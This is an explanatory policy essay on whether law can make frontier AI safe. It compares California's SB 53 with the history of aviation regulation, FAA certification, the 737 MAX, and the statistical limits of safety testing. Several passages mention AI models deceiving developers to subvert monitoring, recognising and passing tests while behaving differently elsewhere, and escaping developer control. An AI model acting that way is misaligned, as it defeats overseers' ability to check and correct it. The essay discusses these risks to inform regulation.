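# Can AI safety be achieved by legislation? The groundwork, planning and international coordination it would require

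## What it would mean for a law to make AI safe

AI safety legislation is law that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Most of it concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time, and the few companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. California enacted one such law in September 2025. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals in Congress at the start of December 2026, and none has passed.

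A legislature can pass a safety law within months, as the US Congress did for aircraft in 1926, but a vote does not tell anyone how to distinguish a safe machine from a dangerous one. People have to work that out, write it down, train inspectors to check it and find a way of making companies comply. Whether legislation can make AI safe depends mostly on how far that other work has got. (A separate proposal, to build AI systems that themselves obey human law, is a matter of engineering and does not come into the question here.)

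California's SB 53 defines its main terms. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive's copy of the act, defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

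The 10^26 figure is a threshold for the compute used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, calls such thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advises governments to be ready to replace the metric as well as the number. The California legislature seems to have had the same worry. It told a state agency to review the definitions every year, and it conceded in the act's preamble that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day be dangerous enough to need their own law.

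### From statute to enforcement

In an established field, the legislature passes a safety law and an agency writes detailed rules under it. Engineers and officials then settle technical standards precise enough for two competent people to agree whether a product meets them. An authorised body certifies each product against the standards before anyone may sell or use it, and someone enforces them by refusing certificates, ordering repairs or fining offenders.

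In the U.S. Code's *General requirements* for aviation safety, for example, Congress instructs the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to promote safe flight by prescribing minimum standards for the design, materials, construction and performance of aircraft. Congress put no figures or test of airworthiness in that section and left both to the agency.

One of the FAA's rules deals with latent failures, which are faults that go unnoticed when they occur. Before *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the rule, the agency could certify an aeroplane with a latent failure that would become catastrophic once a second part failed. Manufacturers must now limit the likelihood of such a pair of failures. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one way to show that they have done so. The manufacturer identifies the ways a system can fail, classes each by severity, estimates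 its average probability per flight hour and compares the estimate with the probability allowed for that severity. This guidance has no legal force, and a manufacturer may propose another method. But the manufacturer must still satisfy the agency, because it cannot sell the aeroplane without a type certificate, the official approval of the design.

The FAA's rule on latent failures took nearly 32 years, even though the agency already had the statutory authority to issue it. The FAA gave the first of the relevant questions to an advisory committee in December 1992. Several working groups came back with inconsistent criteria, so in 2006 the agency set up another group to reconcile them. That group reported in 2010, the FAA published a proposal in December 2022, and the final rule followed in August 2024. In the meantime, the FAA imposed special conditions on novel designs one at a time, and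 the European regulator adopted much of the same material between 2003 and 2020. Giving an agency authority by statute therefore does not ensure that it will produce a good technical standard promptly.

Aviation also has cases where the probability method doesn't work. For emergency evacuation equipment, the FAA says in its guidance that too many factors can lead to an evacuation to calculate the odds, and that it has not managed to define suitable scenarios. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. A regulator can therefore do something useful without quantifying the risk, provided that engineers know which features make the product safer. This matters for AI because people often say that nobody can quantify its risk.

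### A one-line statute

If a law consisted only of the sentence "No frontier model may be released unless it is safe," it would be binding, but every developer that already believed its models to be safe would carry on as before. To change anything, the law would also need an agreed list of harms, a test for them, a competent and independent body to check compliance, a penalty larger than the gain from breaking the rule, a way to learn from failures, and enforcement that reaches everyone able to cause the harm.

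The list of harms comes first because "safe" has no meaning until someone says what the model must be safe against. A model that gives bad tax advice is unsafe in one sense, and no legislature is proposing to ban it for that. SB 53 covers a frontier model that materially contributes, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage, and only by one of these routes:

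- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The cyberattack clause would apparently not cover a hacker who closely directs a model through an attack, because a human is supervising. Even so, there is more agreement here than on anything else the one-line statute would need. Anthropic's draft federal bill, described in the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would let the government block a model over a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

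Loss of control is an unusual product hazard because a model may behave differently when it is under test. A weak brake hose is as weak on the test bench as on the road, and inspecting the right part reveals an aircraft's latent failures. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence about a capable model than about a brake hose, because the model might pass by recognising the test. The California legislature allowed for this possibility. The "critical safety incidents" that developers must report include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Such deception counts only if it occurs outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

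The timing of harm also differs. A defective car injures no customers until it is sold, but a model could escape its developer's control before release, during internal deployment (use within the company). The one-line statute forbids only release, so it would not cover this case. SB 53 partly addresses it by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

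The statute would also need a test of whether a model is safe. Without one, a court has no good way to choose between a developer's opinion that a model is safe and an official's opinion that it is dangerous. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that AI still lacked a rigorous science of evaluation. Better methods may have appeared since, but models have also become much more powerful. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, says that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful.

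Somebody then has to run the test and judge the result. If the developer does it alone, the one-line statute in effect lets companies release models when they think they are ready, as they already do. SB 53 is somewhat similar, because it requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it but lets the company set the risk thresholds. An outside checker must be independent and have enough skill and access to notice what the developer missed. Few people have that skill, and developers also want to hire them.

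A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the expected penalty, *p* × *F*, is greater than *G*, where *p* is the chance that the regulator catches a violation, *F* is the fine and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule. If the regulator catches one violation in four, the fine has to exceed four times the gain. SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation and applies it only to companies with revenue above $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. Fines for multiple violations can add up, and a company may fear the publicity more than the fine. But a fine of that size, by itself, is unlikely to hold back a release worth billions. Certification reduces *G* directly, since a manufacturer without a certificate gains nothing by finishing the aeroplane early.

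Any standard will also be wrong somewhere at first, so the statute would need to give regulators a way to learn from failures. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, recommended in 1999 that manufacturers show an aeroplane can keep flying and land after a flight control jams in any position it can reach, unless such a jam is extremely improbable. The FAA acted on that recommendation, among others, in its 2024 rule. For AI, SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and from 2027 the state will publish an anonymised annual summary. The aviation model only partly carries over to AI, though. Investigators can learn from crashes because the damage from each one is contained, which might not be true of the worst accidents people fear from AI.

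Reach is the need that a single legislature can do least to meet. When Bommasani and colleagues listed notable frontier models in March 2025, three of the eight came from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent. A US statute can restrict what those companies sell in the United States, but it has much less control over what they train in China. A cyberattack or an engineered pathogen would not stay in the country where the model was built. Aircraft regulators have an easier job, because a foreign manufacturer that wants American customers must get FAA approval for its aeroplane.

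### What "achieved" could mean

Much of the disagreement over whether legislation can achieve AI safety comes from people meaning different things by "achieve". It might mean that a law lowers the risk, reduces it to a level people can tolerate, or guarantees safety.

Lowering the risk is the easiest of these standards to meet, and a law can do it even if several of the six needs are unmet. Protecting whistleblowers and collecting incident reports probably helps even without an agreed test for a dangerous model. SB 53 claims little more than this. It states an intent to create transparency and says that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. But almost any sensible law would meet such a modest standard. AP reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that he saw a one in four chance of AI's future going very badly. That figure is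 a personal guess, but if it were right and a law cut the risk in half, the law would be a great success at reducing risk and would still leave a one in eight chance of disaster, far higher than anyone would accept from an airline.

No safety law guarantees safety. Bommasani and colleagues say that even perfectly designed policies cannot prevent every serious harm, and Congress asks the FAA only to work in the way that "best tends to reduce or eliminate" accidents. Some people want something close to a guarantee before anyone builds superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares trying to build it to Russian roulette. If he is right about the stakes, ordinary industrial standards of acceptable risk are far too loose.

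In practice, aviation law brings risk down to a tolerable level, and this is the most useful meaning of safety for AI as well. It also makes the six needs hardest to meet. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable for each kind of harm, and someone has to show that a given model falls below that level. The FAA has a maximum permitted probability for each severity of failure and an accepted way of estimating it. SB 53 has neither. It defines a catastrophe by its size but sets no limit on how likely one may be.

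### When to legislate

Few people in the debate dispute that this groundwork is incomplete. They disagree about what to do in the meantime.

Some advocates want to bind developers now. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking the Senate for mandatory government standards and compulsory independent audits, arguing that companies cannot be trusted to write their own safety rules. Others would wait for better evidence before making any rules binding, and would rely on self-policing until then, as under the voluntary accord that President Trump and leading AI companies signed in September 2026. The signatories have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A third group would stop frontier development until the groundwork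 for legislation exists. Phil Aroneanu, whose organisation Irreplaceable is campaigning for such a halt, told AP that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress enough time to write good law.

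## How aircraft safety became law, and how long the groundwork took

The United States set up federal regulation of aircraft in about seven months. President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. The Secretary of Commerce's duties under the Act included licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and their major components, and investigating accidents, according to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a short biography of the country's first aviation regulator. MacCracken was a lawyer who had learned to fly in the First World War and later campaigned for federal safety rules. By the FAA's account, he took office on 11 August as head of a new Aeronautics Branch in the Commerce Department.

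On 7 December an inspector named Ralph Lockwood carried out the branch's first official airworthiness inspection, testing a Stinson-Detroiter before its delivery to Canadian Air Express. The branch had not yet published any regulations, so Lockwood presumably relied on his own sense of how a sound aeroplane should look and fly. The first regulations came out on 31 December. They required aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce to have a licence and an identification number, required their pilots and mechanics to be licensed, and set operating and traffic rules. In 1927 the branch issued Type Certificate No. 1 to the Buhl Airster C-A3, an open three-seat biplane.

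MacCracken let the industry keep flying while his staff caught up, so for its first few months the licensing system worked more like a register than a test of safety. Owners, pilots and mechanics had until 1 March 1927 to apply for their licences, a deadline he later moved to 1 May, and anyone who had applied could carry on as before until 1 July. The penalty for not applying was $500.

### What Congress had to build on

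By 1926 people had been flying aeroplanes for more than 22 years, and several organisations had tried to make flying safer. *Divided by Design* (Woolard, 2026), an undergraduate history thesis on American air safety, describes three of them.

The federal government founded the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics in 1915 to carry out research. In 1918 the government's Air Mail Service issued written rules requiring its pilots to inspect the aircraft before each flight and run the engine before take-off. The service was still very dangerous. Its managers expected pilots to fly in almost any weather, and in 1919 the pilots went on strike after the service fired two of them for refusing to take off in heavy fog. The three-day strike ended with an agreement that staff at the local airfield would decide whether the weather was safe.

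From 1921 an association of aircraft insurers required every aircraft it insured to be registered with Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing company, which inspected aeroplanes and certified pilots. The United States therefore had a private certification scheme five years before it had a public one, and when MacCracken's branch took over the work, other people had already started to learn how to do it.

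It also helped that the failures were easy to see. An aeroplane that broke up left wreckage in a field, often with witnesses. Most of the victims were on board, and a mistake in one aeroplane's design did not harm people in the next state. The dangers could be obvious without a theory of risk. The Air Mail Service's surplus de Havilland DH-4s had the cockpit between the engine and the mail compartment, so a minor crash could kill the pilot.

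The industry also wanted regulation. According to the FAA's history, aviation leaders urged Congress to pass the Act because they thought the aeroplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. The Coolidge Foundation says they faced a sceptical public, inadequate aircraft, no liability insurance and almost no airports. Some defenders of states' rights objected to a federal law, but the states were slow to act. A careful airline lost customers whenever a careless one crashed, and it had no convincing way to show nervous passengers that it was different until it could get a government certificate.

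### How the FAA certifies an aeroplane today

The Buhl Airster was certified under an early version of what is now a long procedure, set out mostly in Part 21 of the FAA's regulations. Certifying a new airliner usually takes years, and the steps are roughly as follows.

1. The manufacturer applies for a type certificate and submits drawings and basic data on the design.
2. The FAA and the manufacturer settle which requirements apply. Normally these are the airworthiness rules in force on the date of the application, plus special conditions for any novel feature.
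3. They agree on how the manufacturer will show that it meets each requirement.
4. The manufacturer does the analyses and tests. The structure must hold 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service for at least three seconds, and a full load of people must be able to get out in 90 seconds using no more than half the exits. For system failures the manufacturer estimates probabilities, with a limit of about one in a billion per flight hour for the catastrophic ones. FAA staff, or people the agency has authorised to act for it, review the results and witness some of the tests.
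5. FAA pilots fly the aeroplane. If the design meets the requirements and has no unsafe feature, the agency issues the type certificate.
6. The FAA approves the factory's quality system, to make sure that each aeroplane matches the approved design. Each one also needs its own airworthiness certificate before it can fly.
7. Once the aeroplane is in service, the manufacturer must report certain kinds of failure. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that other aircraft of the same design are likely to share, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect the aircraft, modify it or stop flying it.

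The manufacturer and the FAA agree on the requirements and the methods before most of the testing, so a manufacturer that fails a test can't easily argue that it was the wrong test. The type certificate is also never final, because the FAA can issue directives for as long as aircraft of that type are flying.

All of this assumes that the design stays the same from one aeroplane to the next. If the manufacturer makes a significant change, it must get the FAA's approval again, and the two must then decide how much of the original work is still valid. That decision mattered a good deal for the Boeing 737 MAX.

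### Repairs after crashes

The 1926 Act made the Aeronautics Branch responsible for promoting aviation, writing its safety rules and investigating accidents. Combining these duties was a flaw that took decades to fix. Woolard argues that it gave officials a reason to blame a pilot or a broken part when their own standards were at fault.

In 1931 a Transcontinental and Western Air Fokker crashed in Kansas and killed everyone on board, including Notre Dame's football coach, Knute Rockne. Moisture had weakened the glue in its wooden wing. Under public pressure the branch published its findings, and manufacturers moved to metal airframes. In 1935 another crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. Congress responded with the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, which created an independent authority containing a partly separate three-member Air Safety Board to investigate accidents. But in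 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt reorganised the system again and moved the investigators into the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote the safety rules.

The next big change came after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon on 30 June 1956, killing all 128 people on board. They were flying under visual rules in uncongested airspace, so the crews had to see and avoid each other. Air traffic had more than doubled since the war, and the FAA says that little had been done about the risk of collisions. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission adds that investigators traced crashes of this period partly to separate military and civilian traffic control systems in the same airspace. In May 1958, Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill to create a single agency, and the president signed it three months later. The new Federal Aviation Agency, renamed the Federal Aviation Administration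 in 1967, took over the writing of safety rules, while the Civil Aeronautics Board kept accident investigation.

In 1967 the investigators moved to the new National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which does not write rules or certify anything. At first it belonged to the Department of Transportation, as the FAA still does. Congress made it fully independent through a 1974 law.

Crash investigators still had no good way to learn about near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early because they misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. A United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake at the same place some weeks earlier and survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. In 1976 the government started the Aviation Safety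 Reporting System to collect and share reports of such incidents. Pilots and controllers send their reports to NASA, which removes the names, rather than to the FAA, which can suspend their licences. The FAA also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that are reported promptly.

The airlines began pooling safety data later still. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of companies, unions and government agencies, dates from 1997. Higgins, in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, says the group decided early on that airlines would not compete over safety and would share their data openly. He would like AI companies to form a similar group.

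The separate investigator arrived 41 years after the Air Commerce Act of 1926, and confidential reporting 50 years after it. An independent board and a promise not to punish people who report their mistakes were both possible with the technology of 1926. It apparently took a series of disasters for Congress and the agencies to see the need for them.

### How long flying took to become safe

The US government began publishing commercial aviation safety statistics in 1927, according to Airlines for America's *Safety Record of U.S. Air Carriers*. The early safety record was poor. In the first half of 1932, American air transport services had one accident for every 368,185 miles flown, according to *U.S. Air Line Accidents* (1933), and passengers died in six of the 67 accidents.

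The most useful early measure is deaths per passenger-mile. TIME reported a Commerce Department finding that, at the death rate for the second half of 1929, a man who flew 10,000 miles a year on scheduled airlines might expect to die in the 106th year, or one death for every 1.06 million passenger-miles. Six months later, according to TIME's *1.66% Safer*, he could expect to live until the 282nd year. TIME's *Safety Upstairs* gives yearly figures from 1933 to 1939, and the New Zealand newspaper Press printed world figures for the 1950s from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. The table converts them all to the same unit.

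| Period | Airlines | Passenger deaths per 100 million passenger-miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 1929 | US | 94 |
| January–June 1930 | US | 35 |
| 1933 | US | 4.5 |
| 1936 | US | 10 |
| 1938 | US | 4.5 |
| 1939 | US | 1.2 |
| 1952 | World | 1.5 |
| 1959 | World | 1.1 |
| 2006 | World | about 0.03 |

The risk to passengers fell about twentyfold between late 1929 and 1933. It then stopped falling for five years, and in some of those years it doubled. It improved in 1939, straight after the 1938 Act, which suggests the Act may have helped. But only nine passengers died that year, so one more bad crash would have made the figure much worse. TIME credited training, supervision, operating rules and technical aids.

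Longer flights make the rate per mile look better, because much of the danger is in take-off and landing. A rate per departure avoids this problem, and the US Census Bureau's *Transportation Indicators for Motor Vehicles and Airlines* (2003) gives one for US scheduled airlines for every year from 1948 to 2001. The rate varies a lot from year to year, so the next table shows simple averages of the yearly figures.

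| Years | Fatal accidents per million departures |
| --- | --- |
| 1948–1957 | 2.3 |
| 1958–1967 | 1.8 |
| 1968–1977 | 1.1 |
| 1978–1987 | 0.5 |
| 1988–1997 | 0.5 |
| 1998–2001 | 0.2 |

Woolard argues that creating the FAA and the NTSB was necessary for lasting improvement, and that better technology, training and investment depended on it. The averages fit that account reasonably well, since the rate fell after 1958 and fell faster after 1967. But jet engines could also explain the decline, because they replaced less reliable piston engines on most airliners over the same years. Individual years are little help, since the rate was 1.1 in 1956, the year of the Grand Canyon collision, and 3.1 in 1960, after the FAA had started work. The institutions seem likely to have helped, in part because they made every airline adopt improvements that only the best ones would have chosen, but it is hard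 to say how much of the decline they caused.

The latest world figures are far lower. ICAO counted four fatal accidents on scheduled flights by larger aeroplanes in 2025, or 0.11 per million departures, down from 0.27 in 2024. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, which counts a wider set of commercial flights, recorded eight. IATA (2026) reports an average of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016, so flying was still getting safer ninety years after the first law.

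Deaths are a noisier measure. ICAO's total rose from 296 in 2024 to 387 in 2025, even though there were fewer fatal accidents, and the Flight Safety Foundation attributes 260 of the deaths to a single Air India crash in June 2025. The 2025 total works out at 78 deaths per billion passengers. In what was apparently 1929, 18 of the 173,405 passengers on scheduled US lines died, according to *Aeroplane Flying*, a newspaper report of a stockbroker's review. The broker thought this showed how safe flying had become, but it equals about 104,000 deaths per billion passengers, some 1,300 times the 2025 figure. The two figures cover different countries, and ICAO's includes people killed on the ground, but those differences are small next to a factor of 1,300.

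### The international layer

Governments agreed on international rules for aircraft before the United States had a national aviation law. The Paris Convention of 1919 recognised each country's sovereignty over its own airspace and required every aircraft flying internationally to have a certificate of airworthiness issued or validated by its home country. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. The Chicago Convention of 1944 replaced it and created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which now has 193 member states.

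ICAO does not certify aeroplanes and can't ground them, which anyone proposing an AI body modelled on it should bear in mind. It brings countries together through four mechanisms.

ICAO's council adopts minimum standards on matters such as airworthiness, pilot licences and accident investigation, and member states write them into their own law. Under Article 33 of the convention, each country must then recognise the certificates of airworthiness and pilot licences that another member has issued, provided that the other member's requirements meet the minimum. A Japanese airliner can therefore land in Canada without a Canadian inspection of its design. (Selling an aeroplane abroad is a separate matter. The buyer's regulator normally has to approve the design as well, though agreements between regulators let it rely on much of the original work.)

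Under Article 38, a country that can't or won't follow a standard has to notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO tells the other members. This makes it easier to join, because a government does not have to accept every standard in full. But if an aircraft falls short of an airworthiness standard, its certificate must list the shortfall, and the aircraft needs permission from each country it flies into.

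The fourth device is the audit programme, which ICAO added in 1999, more than half a century after the convention. Before that, governments largely had to take each other at their word. Auditors now check whether a country has the laws, inspectors and technical expertise to oversee its airlines. According to ICAO, the worldwide average score reached 69 per cent in 2025. The most common weaknesses were in fixing known safety problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out inspections.

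Common standards have not produced equal safety. Under the same treaty, airlines registered in Africa averaged 9.37 accidents per million flights in 2021–2025, about 50 times the rate of 0.18 for those registered in North Asia, according to IATA. The convention also obliges countries to investigate accidents and report on them, but only 63 per cent of the reports for accidents between 2019 and 2023 met this obligation, and in Africa only 19 per cent did. Differences in reporting do not fully explain the differences in safety, however. The former Soviet states in IATA's Commonwealth of Independent States region completed the highest share of reports, 81 per cent, but had the second-highest average accident rate.

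Enforcement is limited and comes mainly from countries that control valuable markets. Since 1992 the FAA has assessed whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards, and airlines from countries that fail cannot add new services to the United States. The European Union publishes a list of airlines banned from its airspace. A government that ignores ICAO may still respond to restrictions on its national airline.

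### The 737 MAX

By the 2010s the United States had the full system described above, and the FAA still certified an airliner with a fatal flaw, the 737 MAX. One flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The MAX updated an aeroplane that the FAA had first certified in 1967, and in 2017 Boeing obtained an amended certificate for the MAX rather than a new one. Its larger engines sat further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down in those conditions. MCAS relied on a single sensor. In both crashes that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. It had also left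 MCAS out of their manual, with the FAA's agreement.

Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had done much of the certification work. This kind of delegation is old, and the agency could hardly manage without it, because the manufacturer has more engineers and knows the design better. But these employees worked for a company that was in a hurry to compete with Airbus and wanted to spare its customers the cost of retraining pilots. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials who needed to know did not understand the extent of the change.

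The system for learning from accidents also worked too slowly. After the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to deal with a runaway stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS moved. The agency's own analysis suggested that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aeroplane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. China then grounded the MAX, and many other countries followed before the FAA did so on 13 March 2019. Those countries had relied heavily on the FAA's judgement when they first accepted the aeroplane, which saved them a great deal of duplicate work but also meant that they repeated the FAA's mistake.

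The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act for it and made it an offence for managers to put undue pressure on them. The act also required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, and required the FAA to re-examine its assumptions about how pilots react. Congress did not end delegation to company employees, presumably because the FAA could not replace them.

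A mature safety regime can therefore decay. The checks that failed on the MAX remained formally in place throughout, and passengers could not tell from the FAA's approval whether its officials had understood the software. Other parts of the regime still limited the damage. Investigators identified the role of MCAS within weeks of the first crash, foreign regulators could act without waiting for the FAA, and the MAX was grounded worldwide within days of the second crash.

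### "Legislated quickly"

People who cite 1926 as a case of fast legislation have a good argument against waiting for a complete science of safety. Congress did not know why wooden wings broke up when it gave officials the power to inspect aircraft, license people and investigate crashes. It left them to write better rules as they learned. Deaths per mile had fallen a lot by 1933, though the broker's review in *Aeroplane Flying* credited better designs, instruments, airports and pilot training.

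But the Act did not quickly make flying safe. In 1938, twelve years after it passed, a passenger was still about 150 times as likely to die per mile as a passenger in 2006. The seven months also followed 22 years of flying, during which insurers and the Air Mail Service worked out what an inspector should check.

Learning from crashes also meant that many people died, even though each crash did limited damage. Higgins counts about 185,000 deaths in civil aviation accidents since powered flight began. This history supports creating an AI agency early, with authority to inspect models and investigate incidents. It also supports separating the investigators from the rule-writers at the start instead of 41 years later. It gives much less reason to think that the agency would know what to look for.

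## Writing a safety standard for a frontier model: what can be tested

An AI agency would need technical standards to tell its inspectors what to look for. Engineers who build flight controls and nuclear plants have a procedure for writing such requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide it into eight steps and ask how far it works for AI. They are outsiders to AI, but they have long experience of assessing software that people's lives depend on. With an aircraft's autopilot as the example, the steps are roughly these:

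1. Describe the environment in which the system will work, including the aeroplane, the weather, the pilots, and the sensors and how often they fail.
2. State what the system must do there, such as keep the aeroplane's altitude within a certain range.
3. Find the hazards, which are the circumstances in which the system could do harm. The autopilot might push the nose down without a command, for example.
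4. Write safety requirements. These limit how often each kind of failure may happen and call for extra defences, such as a rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
5. Check that the requirements deal with every hazard, including new ones that the remedies create. (A system for putting out fires can itself fail.)
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it, and verify that the specification and the finished system meet the safety requirements.
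8. Put together the argument and evidence that all of this is enough, so that someone can decide whether to let the system into service.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure at step 7, even though the methods used there are fairly basic. The accidents came from step 5, because engineers had overlooked a hazard or had not written a requirement that dealt with it. On the 737 MAX, nobody had dealt properly with the danger of one faulty sensor. Writing good requirements is therefore the hard part even for an aeroplane, which has a known purpose and trained operators.

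### Unknown uses

Step 1 is difficult for a frontier model because its developer does not know where it will be used. The same model may draft a wedding speech, run a company's servers and answer a nurse's question about a dose. At step 2, "do what the user asks, within reason" is too vague for an engineer to check. Without a definite setting or task, nobody can make a full list of the hazards at step 3. The list in California's SB 53 (weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, and loss of control) is a useful start, but it names kinds of catastrophe, not the circumstances that would lead to them.

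Step 4 needs a tolerable rate for each kind of failure. According to Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, government agencies in nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and developers must show that they meet the limit. AI companies mostly govern themselves. Choosing the rate is a political decision as well as a technical one, because people don't accept the same risk from every source. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a judgement that deaths caused by self-driving cars are 100 times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers. At step 5, nobody can check that the requirements cover all the hazards without a full list of them.

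The FAA avoids this problem by certifying aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and looking at software only as part of a particular function in a particular aeroplane. A law that required a certificate for a frontier model, regardless of how anyone used it, would demand something that aviation regulators have never tried.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest two partial remedies. One is to work through all eight steps for a few representative uses to learn which methods work. The other comes from nuclear power, where engineers agree on a set of worst credible events, such as the largest likely tsunami, and design the plant to withstand each one. An AI regulator could write a similar list, though Bloomfield and Rushby warn that covering enough of the possibilities may be difficult.

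A developer also knows its own company much better than the other settings where its model might be used. While it trains a model or uses it internally, it controls the computers, the network and who has access, so it can describe that environment and work out many of the hazards. A standard for training and internal deployment therefore looks easier to write than one for general release, and it would cover the risk of the model escaping before release.

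### Unknown workings

Steps 6 and 7 are hard because nobody understands in detail how a frontier model works. The engineers who write an autopilot can say what each part of the program is for, but the developer of a frontier model writes a training procedure instead. The procedure adjusts a huge number of numerical settings until the model performs well, without producing a description of how the model works.

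Verifying a system normally means comparing it with its specification. Without one, developers have to treat the model as a black box and examine its answers to questions. They use random tests and red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby say such methods give "very low confidence". Better knowledge of models' inner workings would help with both steps, but developers still would not know what their customers were going to do with the model.

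David Dalrymple and others hope to do much better with "guaranteed safe" AI, which would combine a formal statement of what counts as safe, a mathematical model of the world and a program that checks one against the other. The British government's research agency ARIA has a programme along these lines. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome the ambition but say the approach addresses only steps 1, 4 and 7. It leaves out finding the hazards, checking the requirements and making the overall case, which they consider the hardest and most failure-prone parts.

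### Proof by testing

If nobody can explain why a model is safe, a regulator might hope to show that it is by testing it a great many times. Simple arithmetic shows the limits of this approach.

If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. The highest failure rate reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. Then *np* = −ln 0.05, which is about 3, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

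A model that passes all of a thousand tests, for example, could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3 per cent. If the public has a million conversations with it a day, up to 3,000 of them could go wrong.

The limit for catastrophic failures of an aircraft system is about one per billion flight hours. To show by testing alone that a system meets this limit, the manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. In 1993 the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using a stricter target of one failure per billion ten-hour flights. They found that a test of a single system would take 1.14 million years on average to produce one failure, and that a test of 10,000 systems side by side would still take 114 years.

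AI developers have an advantage in testing because models are easy to copy. A million copies could get through three billion hours of testing in about four months. But the public may be running just as many copies. If those run around the clock, a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours means a catastrophe about every six weeks. A rate that is tolerable for an aeroplane component might be far too high for a model in mass use.

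The formula also rests on assumptions that a frontier model doesn't satisfy. The test questions have to resemble the ones the model will meet in use, but a hostile user searches for the one prompt that works and then repeats it. The model has to stay the same, so the count restarts with every new version. It also has to behave in the test as it would elsewhere. Someone has to decide whether each answer was a failure, and Butler and Finelli point out that this can take much longer than producing the answer. Even a developer that completed three billion hours of testing would not have proved much about real use.

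Developers also repair the faults they find, but repeated testing and repair may not make a model safe, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to be found first and the rest are much harder to find. Butler and Finelli examined this process using data from six programs. In one of them, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years (by coincidence, the same figure as before).

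### How aviation does without the test

Aircraft manufacturers get to one in a billion mainly by calculation. They test components until they know roughly how often each one fails, and then combine them so that no single failure is fatal. Suppose three computers vote on each command and each is wrong once in a million times, a rate that testing can establish. If they fail independently, at least two of them will be wrong on the same command about three times in a trillion.

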